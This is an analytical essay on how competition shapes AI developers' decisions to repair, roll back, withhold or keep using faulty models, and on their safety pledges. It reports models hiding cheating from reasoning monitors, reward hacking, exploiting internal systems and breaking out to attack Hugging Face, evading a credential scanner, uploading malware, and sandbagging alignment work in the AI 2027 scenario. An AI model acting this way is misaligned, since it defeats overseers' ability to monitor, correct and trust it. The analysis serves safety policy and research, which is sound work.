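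Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers search these notes for signs of cheating. According to Rogero, a 2025 study by Baker and co-authors found that penalising models during training whenever their notes mention a plan to cheat can lead them to obscure their reasoning while they continue to cheat. The developer then has a model with the same fault and has lost a good way of finding it.

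Even a developer that wants to avoid this can do it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning during training to the system that scored it. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic didn't notice it for a long time. Innocent-looking reasoning from these models is therefore less reassuring, though the error doesn't show that they learned to hide anything.

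According to Rogero, a more successful method is to tell the model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable. Training then rewards the model for something it had permission to do, which makes it less likely to learn a general habit of breaking rules. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and some have found gaps in the method. Its developers recommend combining it with other safeguards.

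### Three days of Mythos training

A middle course between repair and retirement is to return to a snapshot from before the model learned the fault, correct whatever caused it, and resume training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company did this in February 2026 with Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models.

During reinforcement learning, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies. Some training tasks had mentioned a reviewer, and the habit had spread to tasks that didn't. The model was also piling on disclaimers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught these habits, and resumed from an earlier snapshot.

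Starting from an earlier snapshot avoids having to make the model unlearn the behaviour, as retraining it until it passes would. Anthropic can be fairly confident that the snapshot had not yet learned the two habits, and it removed the incentives that had produced them. In terms of the Price equation, Anthropic chose a better-behaved parent and also changed what that parent's successors would learn.

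Three days is about 6% of the seven weeks that the median leading model stays in first place. At the illustrative $100 million a week, a three-day delay would cost about $43 million. Going back meant discarding little work because Anthropic had noticed the habits early. In an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it detected a tendency to cheat only late in training, when going back would have meant discarding much more.

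According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. The company found out only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the models' access and fixed the flaws they had used, but continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon after that they broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

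OpenAI had repaired the system but kept models that training had rewarded for exploiting it. No one can know whether an earlier snapshot would have behaved better. If going back to one had delayed a release by two months, it would have cost nearly $900 million at the same illustrative rate, about 20 times as much as the three days. Competition therefore gives developers a good reason to look for faults early, but it also makes it much harder to act on faults they find late.

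#### What the reversal left in place

The only public evidence about the reversal is Anthropic's own account, which it published six months later while explaining its response to safety incidents. The account also describes remaining problems. By the spring, staff were producing training tasks faster than they could check them. In April the company froze changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults, including opportunities to cheat. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

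Mythos Preview also kept a broader version of the fault. In a risk assessment from April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had observed a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, though it didn't think this significantly raised the risk of the outcomes it was most worried about. The reversal may have removed the two habits staff had noticed, but the model could have learned to put results ahead of rules from many other tasks, before and after those three days.

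Anthropic deliberately trained one of its large models on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating, to see what effect they would have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Qi, Wright and colleagues, who ran the experiment, report that the model had never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack before this training. They expect cheating to become harder to eliminate from large-scale reinforcement learning as models improve. Because the experiment concentrated on tasks that allowed cheating, it exaggerates the effect of an ordinary training run, but it supports correcting the tasks as well as the model.

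### Newer models and old faults

If repairs worked well, each generation of models should misbehave less than the last. Developers have reported some large improvements, such as GPT-6 Astra's on OpenAI's test for unauthorised actions. Rogero collected mixed evidence from outside researchers. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's models. A second group found the same pattern, except among Claude models, and a third found that more capable models cheated less.

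The difficulty of the tasks may explain some of this disagreement. Another study in Rogero's review found that models which don't cheat on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions. A developer could therefore repair a model, see no cheating in its usual tests, and then find that the model cheats when customers give it harder work. Rogero works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes the race to build superintelligence, but his review includes the contrary results.

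Anthropic published an unusually detailed comparison of model generations as part of its investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

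Anthropic rebuilt the scenario as a real simulation and ran newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning also reduced the tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, so better training may account for part of the improvement.

That is progress, but 30% is still high. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real network. The original incidents also show that testing can be incomplete, since Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's notes led them to classify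 the environment as simulated.

### Faults that come with useful persistence

Some faults are hard to remove because they come from behaviour that customers value. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's Saachi Jain finds it difficult to keep an agent within its limits without making it lazy.

Suppose a customer gives an agent 1,000 tasks, and it meets an obstacle in 200 of them. In 180 of these cases it is allowed to work around the obstacle, and in the other 20 it should stop and ask. The original model works around the obstacle every time. The repaired model stops in 18 of the 20 cases where it should, but also in 54 of the 180 where it doesn't need to, because it can't always tell the two kinds of case apart.

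The repair has prevented 18 unauthorised actions but caused 54 unnecessary interruptions. The customer will notice all 54 interruptions, but if only 20% of the unauthorised actions would have been discovered, the customer would have noticed about four. The repaired model therefore looks worse to the customer, and a rival without the repair can advertise a higher rate of completed tasks. A monopolist would also lose some goodwill, but its customers couldn't switch to a competitor.

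This gives the developer a reason to repair only part of the fault. If a weaker repair stopped the model in 10 of the 20 forbidden cases and only 10 of the permitted ones, the model would be much easier to sell, and the developer could still truthfully say it had halved unauthorised actions. Training the model to recognise which obstacles it may work around would be better for everyone, but it takes longer than making the model more cautious in general.

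The stronger repair becomes worthwhile when unauthorised actions do enough damage. A bank may accept 54 interruptions to avoid one deleted database, and the business customers who pay most for agents may be the most cautious. Competition for those customers would reward the stronger repair, provided they can compare how often different models exceed their permissions.

### Automated repair

Repair is getting cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten known faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, in small models with published weights. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods. Each trial took about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.

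The agents tried to improve three to five tests at once. For each test, their score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the new method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall result was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap that a method closed on each test. This penalises uneven repairs. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on one test, the overall result is zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept a further test secret from them.

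For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method beat the original model on the secret test. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in most cases they reduced the fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When agents worked on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over. This fits Anthropic's experience with blackmail and suggests a developer can lower the risk of hiding a fault by using several different tests.

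Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, allowing each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven faults the humans addressed. The comparison favoured the agents, which could revise their ideas after seeing results and had roughly 150 scored attempts, while the humans had one. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, so a full 48-hour search by five agents comes to less than $1,000, not counting the graphics processors.

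If such methods work as well on the largest models, a developer could repair a known fault in days and lose little ground to rivals. Companies might then repair some faults that they would now leave in released models. Early evidence suggests that the approach extends to leading models. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early snapshot of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and the trained snapshot scored close to the released model on the same ten faults.

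The method only works on faults that somebody has already identified and can measure, and nobody had a test for the mixture of real and simulated evidence that Mythos 5 encountered. The researchers found that repairs did little damage to general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions, but they didn't test the effect on an agent's persistence on long tasks. Their results therefore don't show that a developer could cheaply correct overreach without making its model less persistent.

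Chen and colleagues found that the agents themselves cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 work sessions, and excluded those sessions from their results. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score, some built training data that imitated the tests, and others concealed steps that broke the rules. A developer that relied on such agents without checking their work could be told that a model had been repaired when it had only learned to pass the tests.

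## Withheld models that stay in use inside the company

A developer can refuse to sell a model it doesn't trust and still let its own staff use it to write code, run experiments and prepare training material. The company has then withheld the model without retiring it. In terms of the Price equation, an unreleased model can still have successors. If engineers build the next generation from its weights, or train on data it generated, its faults may spread even though no customer encountered them.

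Internal deployment also removes the penalty from customers, who can't leave over a fault in a product they have never used. But the developer uses the model itself, so Grace's point about employers applies to it. A research assistant that invents results wastes the engineers' time, and they may catch it sooner than the public would. A company has more reason to drop an unreliable assistant if its rivals have reliable ones. It has less reason to do so when the fault pleases its researchers, as flattery can, or harms outsiders, such as a firm whose servers the model breaks into to finish a task.

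### The cost of going without

Apollo Research, the group that tested the early Claude snapshot, predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that build them. METR believed that much of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's model development came from AI assistance, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

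Let S be the pace of research with the suspect model and S₀ the pace with the best substitute. Doing without the model for t weeks costs the company

t(1 − S₀/S)

weeks of progress at the faster pace. Suppose the new model doubles the pace of unaided research, while its predecessor raises it by 80%. Going back to the predecessor for ten weeks then costs the company one week of progress, but giving up all AI help for ten weeks costs it five. A company can therefore afford to give up even a very useful research model if the previous one is nearly as good. The formula understates the cost of a long absence, because faster research also produces better research models.

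### Three reasons to keep a suspect model

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubted that a developer would stop using its model after seeing strong signs that the model was working against it (*Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*).

His first premise is that the evidence is ambiguous. A model that tries to copy its own weights to another server may have a lasting disposition to escape, or it may have misread an instruction or imitated a story from its training data, and a single incident seldom shows which. His second premise is that the model brings large benefits, which the company would lose at once by switching it off. His third is that rivals are close behind, so the company could lose its lead during a long investigation, and the new leader's model might behave no better.

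The race models offer a way to see how these premises work together. Count a disaster as a loss of 1 and a rival's safe victory as a loss of e, the measure of enmity used earlier. Let p be the chance that continued use ends in disaster, ℓ the chance that stopping costs the company its lead, and r the chance that the rival's model then causes a disaster instead. The company should stop using the model if

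p > ℓ[r + (1 − r)e]

Ambiguous evidence keeps the company's estimate of p low, while large benefits and close rivals raise ℓ. The table shows how much the threshold can move when r is 0.2.

| Situation | ℓ | e | Stop if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close rival, low enmity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 22% |
| Close rival, high enmity | 0.5 | 0.9 | 46% |
| High enmity, but a good substitute | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% |

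Managers who put the risk at 30% would stop using the model in the first and third situations and continue in the second. Real managers would also have to allow for the risk from whatever they built instead, which would raise all three thresholds. People who look at the same odd behaviour could easily disagree about whether the risk is 10% or 50%, so they might reach different decisions even if they agreed on everything else.

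### The vote in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that centers on whether a company should keep using a misbehaving model internally. The leading American company, OpenBrain, uses 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 for its research. Tests show that Agent-4 performs better on some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs its workings, which suggests that it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also pick up signs of deception and takeover during work unrelated to either.

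Each anomaly could be a false alarm. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and have its predecessor, Agent-3, design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. But OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 for its research and cybersecurity, and the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of executives and government officials has to decide. The chief executive suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

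The scenario in *AI 2027* then divides. In one version, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick repairs, and the warning signs disappear. But the repairs have only hidden the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor to serve its own ends. People eventually lose control of the future, and in 2030 a later AI system kills them all.

In the other version, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate. Researchers question isolated copies from different weeks about the same work, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By the formula above, OpenBrain loses five days of progress for each week it uses Safer-1, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

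The vote has the same margin in both versions, so the scenario gives no reason to think one result is more likely. But the AI Futures Project said it wrote the first ending because it seemed the most plausible, and the second to show how people might stay in control. It considers slowing down the better choice, though it doesn't recommend everything OpenBrain does afterwards.

Slowing down is the right choice in this story mainly because Agent-4 is hostile and the repairs fail, but the committee can't know either of these things. If the probes had raised a false alarm, the same vote would have given up a lead for no benefit. The American government also reduces the loss by making OpenBrain's domestic competitors sell it most of their computing power, which leaves OpenBrain with five times as much as DeepCent. A company without that help would have to expect a higher ℓ.

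Rivals are even closer in a later variant, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where two American companies trail OpenBrain by a month. Tests of Agent-4 are again ambiguous, but the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. Officials think the model is more likely than not misaligned, and that a misaligned model could resist retraining, so an easy repair is no longer an option. They can also use a competitor's model instead. DeepCent, which has stolen a copy of Agent-4, freezes that copy partly because DeepCent's own model is by then nearly as good.

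A close competitor makes stopping easier here, because the decision belongs to a government that can use another American company's model instead. OpenBrain's managers, deciding alone, would have seen that company's success as a loss. Another case in the same story fits commercial incentives better. A company called NeuroMorph immediately takes a model off the market after it contributes to four deaths in a hospital network. NeuroMorph then retrains a successor and, because OpenBrain is pulling ahead, uses it internally without being able to rule out that the fault has only become harder to detect.

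These stories suggest that how close rivals are matters less on its own than who decides, what they can use instead, and whether they still believe the model can be fixed. The stories are not evidence about how real committees behave.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI faced a milder version of the choice in 2026 with a model trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and some staff had limited access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model repeatedly got around restrictions that had stopped earlier models.

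In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack workspace, but it followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then uploaded its method.

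In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the scoring server. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while the program was running. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

The contest incident also shows how a fault in a model used internally can hurt a company competitively. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that an outside firm was testing. The leak probably did OpenAI little harm, because the method was for a small public benchmark. If a model leaked something more valuable, its developer would have a selfish reason to switch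 it off, and that reason would be stronger the closer its rivals were.

OpenAI paused the model's internal use. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. Then it restored limited access. OpenAI doesn't say how long the pause lasted. It announced the mathematical result about two months before 20 July, and by 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks. If the pause began after the announcement, it can't have lasted much more than a month.

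To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The missed misbehaviour included an unsuccessful attempt to access other employees' computing environments without a good reason, which another reviewer might have rated as more severe. The replay also measured how well OpenAI could catch the model, which a better monitor can improve without changing the model's disposition. However, OpenAI reports that improving on the tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, and that it had seen no serious evasion since restoring access.

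By the definitions used here, OpenAI restricted and repaired the model. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

OpenAI's behaviour counts against a strong reading of Shlegeris's argument, that a company with close rivals would ignore a warning. It interrupted the use of a valuable model, stopped training twice for about two weeks or less, and in September abandoned a research model. But the pauses were short, and his first premise hardly applied, because the long-running model's own explanation showed that it was evading the scanner. OpenAI also had other capable models to use while it made repairs. A harder test would be a model that does much of a company's research and arouses suspicion without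 leaving such plain evidence, and no case on the public record in 2026 comes close to that.

### Reasons to keep a faulty model running

OpenAI argues that limited internal use made the company safer, because staff found faults that its tests had missed. The argument is strongest for rare faults. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions once in every 10,000 hours of work, on average. A 1,000-hour test has about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. Using the model internally for 50,000 hours would almost certainly reveal it, but would also produce about five incidents unless somebody noticed the first one and stopped the model.

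Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm an incident can do. An unwanted post on GitHub does little harm, and the company can learn from it. A deleted database does more, and if a model sabotages the monitoring system, the company may not detect the incident and so learn nothing from it.

Retiring a model too early can also destroy evidence. If OpenBrain had deleted Agent-4 at the first warning in *AI 2027*, its researchers could not have questioned the isolated copies, and they might have built the next model in the same way. The faulty model was more useful to them as something to study than as a researcher, and studying it required only a few copies, cut off from one another and from the company's real work.

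Studying a model seldom requires a company to keep it in full use. OpenAI's case is less clear-cut, because the faults appeared during realistic work unlike its existing tests, so limited access is a reasonable compromise. But a company with close rivals has a motive to describe ordinary use as research into the model's faults, and few outsiders could tell the difference. A useful sign would be whether staff stop using the model for work that only advances the next product.

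### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026 Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research meant to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei presented the rule as an experiment and a small first step towards preventing AI systems from improving their successors without human guidance.

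The direct loss of progress is probably small at present. In the earlier example, where the previous model is nearly as helpful, a 14-day wait sets research back by 1.4 days. At the speeds given for Agent-4 and Safer-1, it would set research back by ten days, so the rule would become much harder to keep as models took over more of the research. Anthropic would then face the pressure Shlegeris describes when the wait mattered most.

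The rule applies to a frontier model for two weeks, regardless of how the model behaves. The rule isn't itself corrective selection, but it gives staff time to find a reason for it before the model has influenced a successor. In the earlier example, testers need three weeks on average to find a fault by hand, so they would have a 49% chance of finding it within two weeks. Automated tests could do better. If staff do find a fault in that time, Anthropic still decides what to do about it.

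Tech Trenches reports that alignment, security and safety work are exempt. The exemption makes sense if researchers need the new model to study its faults or to defend the company against hackers, but it also permits use where a deceptive model could do a lot of harm. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 mostly does its tasks as instructed, but it deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it and on research that would lead to its replacement. A rule that barred a new model from product research but let it help judge its own safety would not stop it from sabotaging alignment research.

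The two kinds of research are also hard to separate. OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions better because forgetting them led to misbehaviour, but customers would also pay for better memory. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research is which, with no outside check, as with the pretraining delay. The objection is fair, although Anthropic's rule does include a number, which a rule purely for show would not need.

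Anthropic has also delayed giving its own staff access to new models. Scripps News reports that Amodei described setbacks in launching models both internally and commercially, and said they had led to "costly delays". The report doesn't name the models or say how long the delays were, so the cost can't be estimated. The remark matters because most announcements of restraint concern only what customers can buy. It is consistent with Anthropic's statement to Axios the same month that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

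### What outsiders can require

Most safety rules were designed around public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) observed that many developers' safety policies, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, focused on testing models before public release. Such tests suit products like cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer, but they come too late for a model that can do harm while its developer is still using it privately. *AI Behind Closed Doors* examined how far existing legal frameworks might apply to internal use and made a few recommendations for governing it.

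Some rules now cover models used only inside a company. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. The law doesn't require a company to stop using a model it has decided not to sell.

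Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Scripps News reports that he wants stronger risk assessments that cover internal models. The blogger Zvi (thezvi) supports independent audits of these assessments but expects them to be easy for a reluctant company to satisfy on paper. He points out that Anthropic already wrote a safety framework to comply with SB 53, separate from its own policy.

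Evaluators who work inside a company could see more than any report contains, including which models the staff use and for what. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such evaluators access like an employee's. Zvi says neither has given them quite that much, partly because the companies also have trade secrets to protect. Secrecy that protects research methods from competitors can also hide a suspect model from evaluators. A close race therefore gives developers a respectable reason to limit the access that would show whether they had really stopped using the model.

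## Promises to hold back and rules that bind every developer

A developer might be willing to hold back a faulty model if its rivals did the same, but it usually has to decide without knowing what they will do. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treat this as a game in which each company either develops responsibly or cuts corners. They give the payoffs as letters, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

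### The assurance game

Suppose two developers each find a similar fault in a new model, and each can either hold the model back for repairs or ship it at once. The table shows what one developer gets.

| | Rival holds | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4 | 0 |
| Ship | 3 | 2 |

The developer does better to hold if its rival holds (4 against 3) and to ship if its rival ships (2 against 0). Let p be the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold. Holding is worth 4p on average and shipping is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding is better when p is above 2/3. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. It has the same structure as the trust dilemma described earlier.

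If the payoff for shipping alone rises to 5, perhaps because customers who switch seldom come back, each developer does better by shipping whatever its rival does. Both would still prefer holding back together, for 4 each, to shipping together, for 2 each. Trust can't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because a developer would do better to ship even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

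In general, let a be the payoff when both hold, b the lone holder's payoff, c the lone shipper's, and d the payoff when both ship. A developer should hold if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Askell and colleagues use this condition to list five things that favour cooperation: more trust in the rival, a better result when both hold, a smaller loss for a lone holder, a smaller gain for a lone shipper, and a worse result when both ship. In the assurance game above, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the right direction lowers the trust required from 67% to 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer has a reason to break an agreement as long as a lone shipper earns more than it would if both held, so a remedy has to raise a or lower c.

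More rivals make assurance harder to get. Suppose a developer has five rivals that decide independently, and it gets nothing if it holds and even one of them ships. In the first game, holding is then the better choice only if each rival is at least about 92% likely to hold.

These calculations assume that developers make the decision only once. Askell and colleagues point out that real developers interact repeatedly, and that a company which cuts corners today can expect its rivals to retaliate. The one-shot game therefore probably makes the problem look harder than it is. But real agreements are often vague, and a company may break one without meaning to.

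The game also assumes that both models have the fault. If the rival's model is sound, an agreement to hold back faulty models doesn't stop the rival from releasing it, and the developer that holds back still loses customers to the rival.

### Which game developers are in

Telling the two games apart requires knowing whether a company would ship a faulty model if it were sure that its rivals were holding theirs back. Public statements are little help here. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, report that the employees' letter on pacing eventually drew more than 1,300 signatures. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and called on every leading developer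 to make the same commitment.

Such statements suggest that developers would rather all hold than all ship, but that is true in both games. In either game, a company that means to ship also gains when its rival holds, getting 3 or 5 instead of 2. A company that planned to break an agreement would therefore have as much reason to call for one as a company that planned to keep it.

Conduct is a better guide, but it is hard to interpret when no agreement exists. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, contrasts Anthropic's delay with Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But Anthropic also released new models that month. Google had not promised to wait, and nobody has shown that it knew of a serious fault in any of the four.

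Whether a developer would hold back if its rivals did probably depends on the model's fault. If the model might ruin every developer, there is little to gain from being the only one to ship, and the situation resembles an assurance game. With the milder misbehaviour developers have mostly dealt with so far, the only one to ship keeps its gains, which is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A company's public support for restraint over superintelligence, even if sincere, is therefore weak evidence of what it would do about a model like GPT-4o.

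### Written promises and their exit clauses

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made one of the earliest promises to hold back. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI decides for itself which project qualifies and how close it is. Because the promise depends on a rival's progress, it would not oblige OpenAI to hold back a faulty model of its own.

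Anthropic's 2023 promise came much closer to that. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider giving personal views writes that the company could always revise the policy, and that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

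In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it tests for dangerous capabilities, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in, so this clause may have changed.

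Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that under the same revision OpenAI stopped assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. Ten days later, OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. The old assessments were about propaganda and elections, so they might well have missed the flattery.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the new policy no longer requires the company to stop work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor has already released a similar one, or if Anthropic believes it has no lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through four more versions by 8 July, and the last still had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

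#### Why an exit clause can help

A promise with an exit clause, or conditional restraint, isn't always weaker than an unconditional promise. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a developer that holds back will ship as soon as it sees its rival shipping. If that takes three months, the first to ship gets 5 for a quarter of the year and 2 for the rest, an average of 2.75, which is less than the 4 it would have got if both had held back. The developer that waited averages 1.5 instead of 0. The dilemma is now an assurance game, in which holding back is the better choice if the rival is at least 29% likely to do the same.

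A slower response requires more trust. If the response takes six months, the trust required rises to 67%, and if it takes more than eight months, no amount of trust is enough. Fudenberg and Koh reached a similar conclusion about firms that hide their newest models.

A clause can deter a rival only if it depends on what that rival does. Anthropic's clause depends partly on whether Anthropic itself is ahead. Only one developer can be ahead at a time, so if every company adopted the same condition, at most one would have to pause, and it would know that the others did not. The median leader keeps first place for about seven weeks, so even that company's duty to pause might not last long.

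Both companies' clauses also fit dangerous skills better than bad dispositions, because a rival's release doesn't make a deceptive model any safer to sell.

#### Anthropic's reasons and the reply

GovAI summarises Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem: the danger depends on what all leading developers do, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also complained that governments had been slow to act and had come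 to prioritise competitiveness over safety.

This is the argument from rivalry, made by a company that faces that rivalry itself. The argument holds if Anthropic's position as a leading developer improves what other developers do, and Anthropic has an interest in believing that it does.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (cited earlier as thezvi) credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance. But he thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on, and that this makes later trust harder, both between developers and between developers and governments. In the game, a promise works only by raising the rival's estimate of p. If a company has dropped one pledge under competitive pressure, its next pledge will raise that estimate by less.

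The insider's defence and Mowshowitz's complaint are compatible. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy, but the insider concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably. Rivals and the public acted on that impression and overlooked the right to revise. Anthropic warned investors more plainly. According to Mowshowitz, it wrote in its S-1 that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

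Anthropic still held back after it dropped the pledge, keeping Mythos from general release for months. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Because such decisions are voluntary, rivals can't tell from them what a company will do next time.

A promise to a public official is harder to rewrite. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says that state attorneys general secured commitments from the company on safety and security decisions. The group believes these commitments cover how OpenAI tests and supervises an unreleased model and how soon it resumes training after an incident, so it wants OpenAI's nonprofit to answer for the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear whether the attorneys general would enforce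 the commitments, but at least someone other than OpenAI can interpret them.

### The race to the top

Anthropic answers the charge that it has joined a race to the bottom by arguing that competition can also spread good practice, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". One company shows that a precaution is possible, and others copy it because employees, customers and journalists start to expect it. Rivals can be moved to adopt the precaution even if they don't think it is right, as long as they believe they will lose people without it.

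His main evidence comes from hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media.

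In the game, this mechanism gives a company an extra reward for holding back, whatever its rival does. An extra 1.5 points turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which 50% confidence that the rival will hold back is enough for a company to do so too. An expected penalty of 1.5 points for shipping would have the same effect. So if enough good engineers refused to join a company that shipped deceptive models, they could replace a regulator.

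Amodei gives no figures and doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. The safety framework is a better-documented example. Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote frameworks after it did, and that California and New York then put the idea into law. Mowshowitz, a tough critic, accepts this. But writing a framework is much easier than giving up a finished model. Practices spread most readily when they are easy to adopt and visible to others, so retiring a model for a fault nobody outside the company has noticed is less likely to spread, because it is difficult and hard for others to see.

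Bad practice can spread in the same way. OpenAI published its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic adopted one. There is no evidence that Anthropic copied it, but each clause of this kind makes it easier for the next developer to defend its own.

The most serious of Zvi Mowshowitz's objections to the strategy is that Anthropic stays near the front to influence other developers, which pushes them to build more powerful systems faster. This might be a fair exchange if the safety practices at the "top" were good enough, but he thinks they are still badly inadequate, so the industry speeds up without getting the safety it needs.

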